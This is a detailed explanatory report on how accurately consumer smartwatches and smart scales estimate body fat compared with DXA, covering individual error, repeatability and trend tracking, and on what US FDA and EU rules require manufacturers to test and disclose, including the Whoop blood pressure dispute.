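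Individual readings vary by just under 6 points on either side of the line, according to a rough calculation from the published correlation. The watch's error (watch minus DXA) would then usually be between −2 and +9 points for someone with 10% body fat, and between −9 and +2 for someone with 50%. A single range for everyone, −6.1 to +7.9, is wrong for both. For very lean people, it includes large underestimates that are unlikely and excludes some of the large overestimates that do occur.

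Cheaper devices have the same problem. Siedler, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the reliability and cross-sectional and longitudinal validity*, compared 15 impedance devices with a four-compartment model in 73 adults. Fourteen were consumer models costing about $24 to $349. Six of the 15 overestimated body fat in lean people and underestimated it in people with a lot of fat. Siedler and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may restrict the output to normal-looking values, or may have developed their equations on people who were too alike.

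### Repeatable readings can still be wrong

Repeatability is how closely a device agrees with itself when nothing about the person has changed. Wong and colleagues scanned each participant twice within ten minutes, and the body scanner's typical repeat error for women was 0.44 kg of fat. When someone compares two scans, both contain this error, so the typical error of the difference is √2 × 0.44 kg. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the range that holds 95% of such differences. Because 1.96 × √2 is 2.77, the smallest change that is unlikely to be repeat error alone, called the least significant change, is

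2.77 × 0.44 kg = 1.2 kg.

A woman whose second scan shows 1 kg less fat may have lost none. For men, the scanner's least significant change was 1.7 kg. For DXA, it was 0.7 kg for women and 0.8 kg for men. Wong and colleagues found no significant differences in the scanner's repeatability by age, BMI or ethnicity, but did not publish the figures.

For women, the scanner typically differed from DXA by about 2.9 kg, more than six times its repeat error. Most of the error for a given woman must therefore recur in every scan. If the scanner measures her fat as 3 kg too low today, it will probably do much the same tomorrow.

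A device can give consistent readings that are far from correct. One scale in the test by Siedler and colleagues read 11.7 points too high on average, but its least significant change, the smallest change that can be distinguished from measurement error, was no more than 0.8 points.

Five other scales were suspiciously repeatable. When participants stepped off and straight back on, the second reading never differed from the first by more than 0.1 points. Siedler and colleagues suspect that the software limits how much a reading can change within a few minutes on the same user account, so they ranked these scales joint last for repeatability instead of first. If they are right, a buyer learns almost nothing about such a scale's repeatability by stepping on it twice in a row.

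#### Posture and water

Two readings taken minutes apart don't reflect day-to-day changes in a person's body. Lepley and colleagues name hydration as the main source of interference, since a watch shows more fat when its wearer is dehydrated.

Posture matters too, because body fluid moves toward the legs when a person stands. Vallecillo-Bustos, Compton and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of postural orientation on body composition and total body water*, tested a Galaxy Watch4 on 69 women and 48 men. Participants spent at least ten minutes sitting, standing or lying down before each reading. The women's average reading was about half a point higher lying down than standing, while the men's hardly changed.

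One woman's reading can shift by more than the average. Calculated from the published test statistics, the standard deviation of the individual shifts was about 1 point, so most would fall between −1.6 and +2.5 points. Some of this variation is ordinary repeat error, since the researchers refitted the watch each time. A woman who measures herself standing in January and lying down in March could still see her reading change by 2 points when her body fat has not changed.

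Keeping to one posture removes only a small part of the watch's total error. In every posture, the limits of agreement with DXA extended about 7.5 points either side of the average difference for women and about 10 points for men.

### Does following the trend work?

Suppose a scale always reads 3 points too high for one person. If their body fat falls from 30% to 27%, the scale shows 33% and then 30%, so it measures the change correctly. With proportional bias, the error varies with body fat, so the measured change is wrong too. If the watch's line also holds for one person over time, a true loss of 10 points would appear as 8.3.

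*Relative validity of bioelectrical impedance analysis in estimating body composition in women* appears to support the advice. It followed women from two weeks to six months after giving birth and found a correlation of 0.97 between changes in fat mass measured by impedance and by DXA. Impedance understated the loss by an average of only 0.5 kg, with limits of agreement of −1.7 to +2.6 kg for individual changes. But much of this agreement may come from the women's weight loss, which any scale can measure. The two methods disagreed more when the distribution of body water had changed.

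Two methods can agree on a group's average change and still disagree about one person's. In *Bioelectrical impedance analysis to estimate body composition, and change in adiposity*, 34 overweight or obese adolescents lost an average of 1.5 points of body fat according to both DXA and a Tanita device. The published spread and correlation imply that the two methods could differ by about 6.5 points in either direction for one adolescent, so the device could show a loss of 5 points for someone who had gained 1.

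#### Fifteen devices over three months

Siedler and colleagues measured 37 of their participants again after 12 to 16 weeks. About half had gained body fat and half had lost it, with changes ranging from −5.0 to +7.5 points. Guessing "no change" for everyone would have given a typical (root mean square) error of 2.9 points. The devices' typical errors ranged from 1.9 to 2.9 points, so the best device's error was about a third smaller than the guess's, and the worst device was no more accurate than the guess. Seven devices systematically underestimated both gains and losses. Models with electrodes for both hands and feet were generally more accurate than those with electrodes only under the feet.

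Siedler and colleagues suggest, based on the repeat readings, that a change of 1.4 points or more on any of these devices is probably real. They add that the threshold would be higher for readings taken on separate days. The three-month results suggest that it should be much higher, because a typical error of 1.9 points means that a measured change can easily be off by 3 or 4 points.

Some of that error comes from the reference method rather than the devices. The four-compartment model took its body water value from a research impedance device, the ImpediMed SFB7. Any error that the SFB7 shared with the consumer models would have made the consumer models look more accurate than they were.

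#### Air Force cadets over 12 weeks

In 2022, Brandner and colleagues called for research on whether smartwatches can track changes in body fat. *Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Validity of Automated Body Composition Methods* (Graybeal, Puleali’i and colleagues, 2026) tested this in US Air Force officer cadets during a 12-week training programme. It compared six methods with DXA in 57 cadets at the start and in the 50 who returned at the end. The last row of the table is calculated from the published DXA changes.

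| Method | Single readings within 5 points of DXA | Changes within 2 points of DXA | Typical error of the change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Galaxy Watch 6 | 82% | 54% | 2.8 |
| Handheld near-infrared device | 75% | 62% | 2.2 |
| Research impedance device (SFB7) | 65% | 30% | 4.0 |
| Phone app using photographs | 56% | 70% | 2.1 |
| Air Force formula, app's measurements | 56% | 64% | 2.3 |
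| Air Force formula, tape measure | 39% | 64% | 2.5 |
| Guessing "no change" | – | – | 2.0 |

(The article gives the near-infrared result as both 75.4% and 39 cadets, but 39 of 57 would be 68%.)

The watch gave the most single readings close to DXA's but was second worst at tracking change. The phone app tracked change best, although it recorded an average change of almost zero, compared with a loss of 0.85 points on DXA. No method had a smaller typical error than the guess.

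Graybeal and colleagues conclude that the watch, the near-infrared device and the app are accurate alternatives to DXA, including for monitoring. Their data support this more strongly for a single reading from the watch than for changes measured by any of the devices. However, tracking change was a hard test here, because the cadets' body fat changed so little that DXA's own repeat error would have made up part of the measured changes. The devices might do better with people who lose 10 percentage points of body fat.

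The article gives these results only for all 57 cadets together, although 26 were women and 30 were Black. Readers can't tell whether the watch tracked change equally well for women and men.

#### Making a trend more reliable

Siedler and colleagues recommend measuring on the same device each morning, after fasting overnight and using the toilet, and comparing averages of several days' readings. If the daily errors are random, averaging seven mornings reduces the error by a factor of √7, or about 2.6. Averaging doesn't correct a lasting shift in the readings, such as one caused by extra body water from a new medicine.

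A change larger than the threshold doesn't show that DXA would find a change of the same size, or even in the same direction, according to *Agreement of Bioelectrical Impedance Analysis Prediction Equations with Dual-Energy X-Ray Absorptiometry*, which followed older women in strength training. A trend on a home scale is therefore most believable when it is large, lasts for weeks and agrees with other evidence, such as a smaller waist.

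### Ways to report individual error

The share of people whose readings fall within a stated tolerance is easy to understand and to compare across groups. The next table shows these shares, estimated from the averages and limits that Carrier and colleagues published, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve.

| Body fat reading | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Watch within 3 points of DXA | 65% | 53% |
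| Watch within 5 points of DXA | 88% | 77% |
| InBody within 5 points of DXA | 53% | 60% |
| InBody within 5 points, after adding 4.6 to every reading | 94% | 95% |

The watch would be off by more than 5 points for about one in eight women and nearly one in four men. A company should choose the tolerance before the test, as it should with an equivalence window.

A plot can show patterns that a table of groups would not show. Kostrna and colleagues plotted each participant's calorie error against their body fat, with a separate line for each brand of watch. The absolute error rose more steeply with body fat for Garmin and Samsung than for Apple. They also tried to measure skin colour with a meter and an imaging system, which would have allowed a similar plot for skin tone. Both gave unreliable results, so they used self-reported skin type instead.

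#### Showing the user a range

An app could display a body fat reading as "25%, probably between 17% and 31%". The range is a prediction interval, which is meant to contain the true value for a stated share of people. The app has to calculate it from the reading, because the user's true body fat is unknown.

An interval that covers 95% of all users can cover a smaller share of one group. If the errors in each sex follow a bell curve, the watch's overall limits of agreement contain about 97% of women but only 92% of men, so a man is more than twice as likely as a woman to have a true value outside the displayed range. By the worst-case formula that Walston and colleagues used for accuracy, an interval that covers 95% of all users could cover only 50% of a group that makes up 10% of users.

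The company could instead calculate separate intervals for women and men and adjust them for proportional bias. The intervals below are estimates from the published averages, standard deviations and correlations. They assume a straight-line relationship and equal scatter at every reading.

| Watch reading | Same limits for everyone | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7–21% | 7–21% | 5–20% |
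| 25% | 17–31% | 18–31% | 17–32% |
| 35% | 27–41% | 28–41% | 28–44% |

The common interval works well for women but is too narrow for men. At a reading of 35%, it excludes values that are quite plausible for a man. All these ranges predict what a DXA scan would show, which can depend on the DXA machine. In *Reference method matters*, Ramirez, Bustami and colleagues (2026) found that a body scanner's agreement with DXA varied with the DXA system they used.

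Separate intervals need enough people in each group. Without assuming that errors follow a bell curve, a company can use the range from the smallest to the largest error among n people. The probability that this range contains the next person's error is (n − 1) ÷ (n + 1), so reaching 95% takes 39 people. With 16 people, this range is still the widest interval the data can support, but it reaches only 88%.

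The 95% is the share of people whose true value falls within the interval, but users could also mistake it for the share of their own mornings when this happens. Most of a person's error recurs, so if their true value lies well outside the interval today, it will probably lie outside tomorrow as well, however often they repeat the measurement.

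## What must manufacturers test and publish, and what do they disclose?

In the United States, a company can sell a smart scale or watch for general wellness without publishing its accuracy, either overall or for any group. If the product is a medical device, the company usually has to send evidence to the FDA before selling it. The FDA recommends breaking down results by sex, age, race and ethnicity, but the public often can't see them. European Union law will require more for some medical AI, but the requirements did not yet apply in December 2026.

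### Wellness product or medical device?

A product's classification depends mainly on what the company says it is for. US law excludes software from the definition of a medical device if it is meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. For other low-risk wellness products, the FDA's policy is not to check whether they are devices.

The FDA issued its current policy, *General Wellness* (2026), on January 6. It covers low-risk products intended only for wellness, which excludes any that pierce the skin, are implanted or use a hazardous technology such as a laser. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its rules on premarket review, labelling, manufacturing quality or the reporting of malfunctions and injuries for these products. In its example of an app that records exercise, the FDA accepts that inaccuracy is a risk, but doesn't treat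 it as a safety risk as long as the company makes no claims about disease. The FDA also says that being covered by the policy doesn't show that a product works.

The 2026 version sets conditions for sensors that estimate values such as blood pressure, blood oxygen or heart rate variability. A company can't present its product as a substitute for an authorized device, mention diagnostic thresholds or call the readings "medical grade". If the values "mimic those used clinically", the company must have validated them.

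| | General wellness product | Medical device |
|---|---|---|
| Typical claim | Helps you follow your fitness or weight | Detects signs of a disease |
| FDA review before sale | None | Usually required, with exemptions for some types |
| Evidence of accuracy | Validation if the values mimic clinical ones | Depends on the type of device and its risk |
| Results by sex or race | No specific requirement | Recommended for clinical studies |
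| Publication | Encouraged | The FDA publishes a summary of most devices it reviews |

Under advertising law, the Federal Trade Commission expects a company to have evidence for a health claim before making it, but the company doesn't have to publish that evidence.

#### What counts as validated

At an online meeting for manufacturers, the FDA said that a company can validate a value in various ways, including its own tests or a study in a peer-reviewed journal. The agency encourages companies to publish the results and may request a summary if they don't. It has set no specific requirements for validation and only encourages manufacturers to consider existing standards, so a company could test mostly young White men and still describe its readings as validated.

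Following a standard doesn't guarantee equal accuracy either. ISO 81060-2, the international standard for blood pressure monitors with a cuff, requires at least 85 participants, at least 30% of them women and at least 30% men. The average error must be no more than 5 mmHg (the usual unit of blood pressure) and the standard deviation no more than 8. Suppose a monitor is right on average for men but reads 8 mmHg too high for women, with a standard deviation of 5 within each sex. If 30% of participants are women, the overall average error is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 mmHg and the overall standard deviation is √(5² + 0.3 × 0.7 × 8²), or 6.2. The monitor meets both limits, although an error of 8 mmHg could wrongly put many women above the threshold for high blood pressure.

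The guidance also leaves the status of some products unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* describes the 2026 update as a partial response to a lack of clarity that also affected wellness chatbots and AI analysis of health data.

### The Whoop dispute

The FDA's position on blood pressure features changed during a dispute with Whoop, which makes fitness bands. In 2025 Whoop introduced Blood Pressure Insights. According to MedTech Dive, the feature estimated the wearer's systolic and diastolic pressure each day from heart rate and blood flow during sleep.

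The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025), sent on July 14, called Whoop's blood pressure feature an unauthorized medical device. The agency argued that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever disclaimers the company adds. It cited Whoop's phrase "medical-grade health & performance insights", a gauge coloured green, yellow and orange, and people who were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

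The FDA also considered the feature too risky to be a wellness product. Someone with hypertension who got a falsely low reading might be reassured and go without treatment. A doctor who then measured a high value might attribute it to nervousness at the clinic. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so the person might not notice the mistake.

Whoop replied that its blood pressure feature was for wellness and that the law excluded it from the definition of a device. Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reports that the company refused in August to disable it.

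In *WHOOP, There It Is*, Karow (2026) criticizes both the FDA and Whoop. If every measurement that can help diagnose a disease made a product a medical device, bathroom scales would be medical devices too, because doctors use weight to diagnose obesity. But users had to calibrate Whoop's feature with a blood pressure cuff, which is a medical device, and Whoop sold the feature in the same subscription tier as FDA-cleared features. Karow thinks this encouraged customers to see it as medical.

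In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA abandoned the argument that measuring blood pressure is always medical, according to Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026). The FDA's new examples include a wrist-worn product that estimates blood pressure optically as part of a report on activity and recovery. It qualifies as a wellness product if its blood pressure values are validated and its marketing does not imply medical use.

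The FDA dropped the case on June 17, 2026. Its *Closeout Letter* (2026) attributes the decision to Whoop's changes to the feature and its labelling, and to changes in the agency's own guidance. The letter doesn't list Whoop's changes. In January, Karow found that Whoop had removed the words "medical" and "clinical grade" but seemed to have changed little else, so the company may have made further changes before June.

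The decision applies only to the modified feature, and the FDA did not say that the feature's readings are accurate. Neither letter covers whether the readings are equally accurate for women and men, or on light and dark skin. The danger the FDA described in 2025 would be greatest for any group whose blood pressure the band underestimates.

Apple's hypertension alert also uses the optical pulse signal, but it tells users they may have a disease, so it is a medical device. Apple had to submit a study to the FDA, which published comparisons by sex, race and skin tone. Whoop's feature gives users blood pressure figures, which Apple's alert does not, but the FDA's policy does not require public results for Whoop's feature.

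### Where smart scales fall

A smart scale sold for weight management or fitness fits the FDA's definition of a wellness product. The FDA's examples of wellness claims include helping people maintain a healthy weight or reach weight-loss goals, but a claim to diagnose or treat obesity is not a wellness claim.

The guidance contains no example about smart scales. The FDA's device category for instruments that measure the body's electrical impedance includes body-composition analyzers, but the agency exempts these analyzers from premarket notification if they aren't intended to diagnose or treat a medical condition. A company can therefore usually sell a body fat scale without an FDA review of its accuracy, whether the scale counts as a wellness product or as an exempt device.

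It is unclear whether body fat percentage mimics a value used clinically, because dietitians and doctors use it but usually diagnose obesity by BMI. If the FDA decided that body fat percentage does mimic a clinical value, scale makers would need validation. The app's wording also matters. A scale that shows "28% body fat" and a trend line looks like a wellness product, while one that labels its owner "obese" may refer to a disease or diagnostic threshold, which the policy doesn't allow.

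A manufacturer can sell a calorie-tracking app as a wellness product and claim that a healthy weight may help people live well with type 2 diabetes. At its meeting for manufacturers, the FDA said that wellness products with this kind of disease-related claim don't use sensors to estimate bodily values. A manufacturer therefore probably couldn't make the same claim for a scale that estimates body fat electrically and still sell it as a wellness product.

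One scale can also combine functions that the FDA reviews with functions that it doesn't. *Home longevity scales generate data that outruns clinical evidence* (Shroff, 2026) describes the Withings Body Scan 2, which takes more than sixty measurements in 90 seconds, including body composition, nerve activity and the stiffness of the arteries. As of February 2026, regulators were still reviewing some of the heart measurements. If the FDA clears one of them, the clearance will not show whether the scale's body fat reading is accurate.

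### What the FDA asks of AI-enabled devices

Most AI-enabled medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, point out that this process can pass weak evidence from one generation of products to the next. If nobody tested the older device separately in women and men, showing that the new one is equivalent doesn't supply those missing results.

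The FDA has recommended subgroup analysis for years. It published guidance on sex-specific data in device studies in 2014 and on data by age, race and ethnicity in 2017. In January 2025 it published a draft specifically about AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft recommends that companies:

- describe the people in the training and test data, and explain how well they represent the intended users
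- report performance with confidence intervals, both overall and for relevant subgroups, such as those defined by sex, age, race, ethnicity or severity of disease
- tell users about known limitations, including groups for whom the device may work less well.

It also includes a sample model card, the short public document that Mitchell and colleagues proposed six years earlier. A company could use the card to give subgroup results to buyers as well as to the FDA.

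The draft was probably not yet final in December 2026. In October, Taylor reported that AI guidance was among the FDA's priorities for the fiscal year that had just begun. Even the final version would only contain recommendations, although a company that ignored them could expect questions during the review. Unlike the FDA's separate draft on pulse oximeters, this one sets no minimum number of people per subgroup, so a company could follow it by reporting a result for eight Black participants with an uncertainty interval too wide to be useful.

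None of this applies to wellness products. A company that adds AI to a body fat scale doesn't have to follow the draft unless it makes a medical claim.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 26, 2021, although some older devices can stay on sale under the previous rules until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. Like US law, it doesn't treat software for lifestyle and well-being as a medical device, so it doesn't require the maker of a fitness scale to have clinical evidence.

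The EU's medical device regulation requires clinical evidence that suits a device's intended purpose. A company that runs a clinical study must describe in the study plan how well the participants represent the target population. The regulation has no general requirement to report accuracy by sex or race. Companies must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and for devices in the highest risk class. A watch alert normally belongs to a lower class, so European buyers may see less of the evidence than US buyers, who can read the FDA's summary.

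The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is more specific about groups. It treats an AI medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, as with most diagnostic software. The provider will have to use data sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on, and check that data for bias. The instructions must give the system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate", which leaves room for dispute.

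European privacy law restricts the use of data on race and health, which makes subgroup tests harder. The Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias if they can't do so with other data, subject to safeguards.

The Act as adopted would apply these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year, and in December it proposed relying more on medical-device law for such products. On either timetable, the duties did not apply to medical devices in December 2026, and they would not cover an ordinary fitness scale even after taking effect.

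### Voluntary reporting standards

Researchers have written their own standards, which companies and journals can adopt.

| Standard | What it covers | What it asks for by group |
|---|---|---|
| STANDING Together | Health datasets and the AI developed from them | Who is in the data, how demographic categories were recorded, who is missing, and performance in groups at risk of harm |
| TRIPOD+AI | Studies of models that predict or diagnose a condition | Participants' characteristics, methods used to address fairness, and performance with confidence intervals, including in key subgroups |
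| INTERLIVE heart-rate protocol | Tests of consumer wearables against a reference method | A description of the participants, the test conditions, the handling of data and the statistical analysis |

STANDING Together published 29 recommendations in December 2024, with contributions from more than 350 people from 58 countries. Under these recommendations, developers should identify in advance which groups could be harmed in the setting where the system will be used. For a watch that detects an irregular pulse, these might include people with dark skin or poor circulation. A developer that followed the recommendations would have to check whether its dataset recorded skin colour, and report if it did not.

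TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist that Collins and colleagues published in 2024, suits a hypertension alert or a disease-risk model. It is less suitable for a body fat scale, whose error is the difference between its reading and a reference measurement. A scale study needs limits of agreement or another measure of individual error, which researchers don't usually report for disease-prediction models. INTERLIVE, a European network of six universities and Huawei, covers this kind of comparison for heart rate, steps and some other readings from wearables. Body fat needs its own protocol, with rules on posture, food, drink and the choice of reference method.

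These rules mainly cover what to report, so a study can follow them without recruiting enough people. A researcher who tests a watch on 50 White adults can report that openly, but the study won't show how the watch works on dark skin. Researchers also decide which subgroups are "key".

*Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, found that the accuracy of wearables was reported so inconsistently that combining the results was almost impossible. The earlier reviews met an average of only 6 of 16 quality criteria, and 38% included any assessment of the risk of bias. The 2026 review describes the lack of a common standard for wearable research as a major obstacle.

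### An audit of 1,357 devices

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for clinical trials of all 1,357 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. They used trial numbers in the FDA's public summaries to find records on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, then searched for published articles.

| Evidence | Devices or trials | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
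| Results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed article | 12 | 0.9% |
| Any subgroup analysis | 9 | 0.7% |
| Analysis by sex | 5 | 0.4% |
| Analysis by age | 4 | 0.3% |
| Analysis by race or ethnicity | 3 | 0.2% |

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for subgroup analyses only in the 34 registered trials, so the 0.2% in the last column doesn't show the share of devices for which companies analyzed results by race. Lin and colleagues read the FDA's summaries of 691 devices and found subgroup results for 8.7%. Companies can also submit analyses to the FDA that never become public.

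The fairer figure is 9 of 34 trials (26%), but that too may exaggerate how often companies published an average and withheld the details. At most 24 of the trials had results in the registry or in an article, and fewer if some had both. Many of the others may have lacked a subgroup analysis because no results had been reported. The search could also have missed trials whose registry numbers weren't in the FDA's summary.

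The trials were often too small to support firm conclusions about subgroups. Nine had fewer than 100 participants and another 16 had between 100 and 500. In a trial of 100 people, a group that makes up 14% of participants has 14 members, and only a few of them may have the disease. Five of the 12 heart-device trials excluded pregnant women, and trials of brain devices often excluded people who didn't speak English.

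Over three quarters of the 1,357 devices are for radiology, so the audit provides little direct evidence about watches. But medical devices face stricter rules than wellness products, so if public subgroup evidence is rare for products the FDA reviews, there is little reason to expect more of it for products it doesn't review.

### What individual companies publish

Apple's documents for its hypertension alert are among the more informative for a consumer product. They give the sample size, and they report overall accuracy and comparisons by sex, race, ethnicity, skin type, age and BMI with confidence intervals. But the comparisons are ratios, so users can't find the alert's actual sensitivity for their own group. The closest measure of individual error for a yes-or-no alert is the share of people who get a wrong answer, and Apple gives that only for everyone combined.

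Apple disclosed less about its cardio fitness estimate. Yfantidou and colleagues criticized the white paper on it for giving only overall results. Because this is a wellness estimate, Apple had no FDA review to prepare for. How much a company discloses can therefore differ a great deal between two features of the same watch.

Samsung's support page for body composition gives only the overall correlation with DXA, with no results by sex or race and no figures for individual error. Independent studies of Samsung's watches are far more useful, although most tested models that are now several generations old.

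Innolitics' digest of the FDA file on the second version of Samsung's sleep apnoea feature, a medical device, gives the sample size and overall accuracy. It describes the results as consistent across groups but gives no figures to support this.

A more useful page for a body fat scale would need only one small table listing, for each group, the number of people tested, the mean bias with its confidence interval, the limits of agreement and the share of readings within 5 percentage points of DXA. The company should also name the software version, since an update can change the equation that estimates body fat.

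### Why companies disclose so little

Nobody requires companies to run larger tests, and they also have financial reasons not to. Abulibdeh and colleagues explain that young medical-AI companies depend on short funding rounds, and that investors value them more for FDA clearance than for evidence of benefit. Insurers may pay for a cleared device even if it hasn't been shown to help patients. Trials at several hospitals are slow and expensive, and an unfavourable result could reduce the company's sales.

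Subgroup tests add to the cost. By the earlier calculation, showing that an unbiased body fat scale is accurate to within 1 point on average takes about 110 people per group, so testing women and men in five racial groups would take about 1,100 DXA scans. A small company may reasonably object to that, but the cost doesn't justify withholding results it already has. If its existing test included 60 women and 60 men, it could publish the average error for each sex in an afternoon.

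Whoop's chief executive, Will Ahmed, argued on television in August 2025 that regulation could hold back innovation, and that the company's members wanted it to fight for the blood pressure feature. Karow replies that medical-device companies have innovated for decades while following the rules. Members' enthusiasm isn't evidence that the feature is accurate, since most of them have no reference measurement to compare with their readings. Publishing test results wouldn't have prevented Whoop from selling the feature.

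Some companies treat their equations as trade secrets. That is a reason not to publish the coefficients, but they could still publish an equation's average error in women, because a competitor couldn't reconstruct the equation from it. Frequent software updates are a better excuse for missing evidence, because a study may be out of date before it is published. Companies could keep the raw sensor recordings and reference measurements from one group of volunteers and test each new version of the software on them. New sensors would still need a new test with volunteers.

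Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that a lack of published evidence doesn't prove that oversight was poor, since the FDA also receives confidential data and reports of problems. A company may say that the FDA has seen more evidence than the public has, but doctors and patients can't check that evidence. The maker of a wellness scale can't make this argument, because the FDA normally hasn't reviewed the scale's accuracy.
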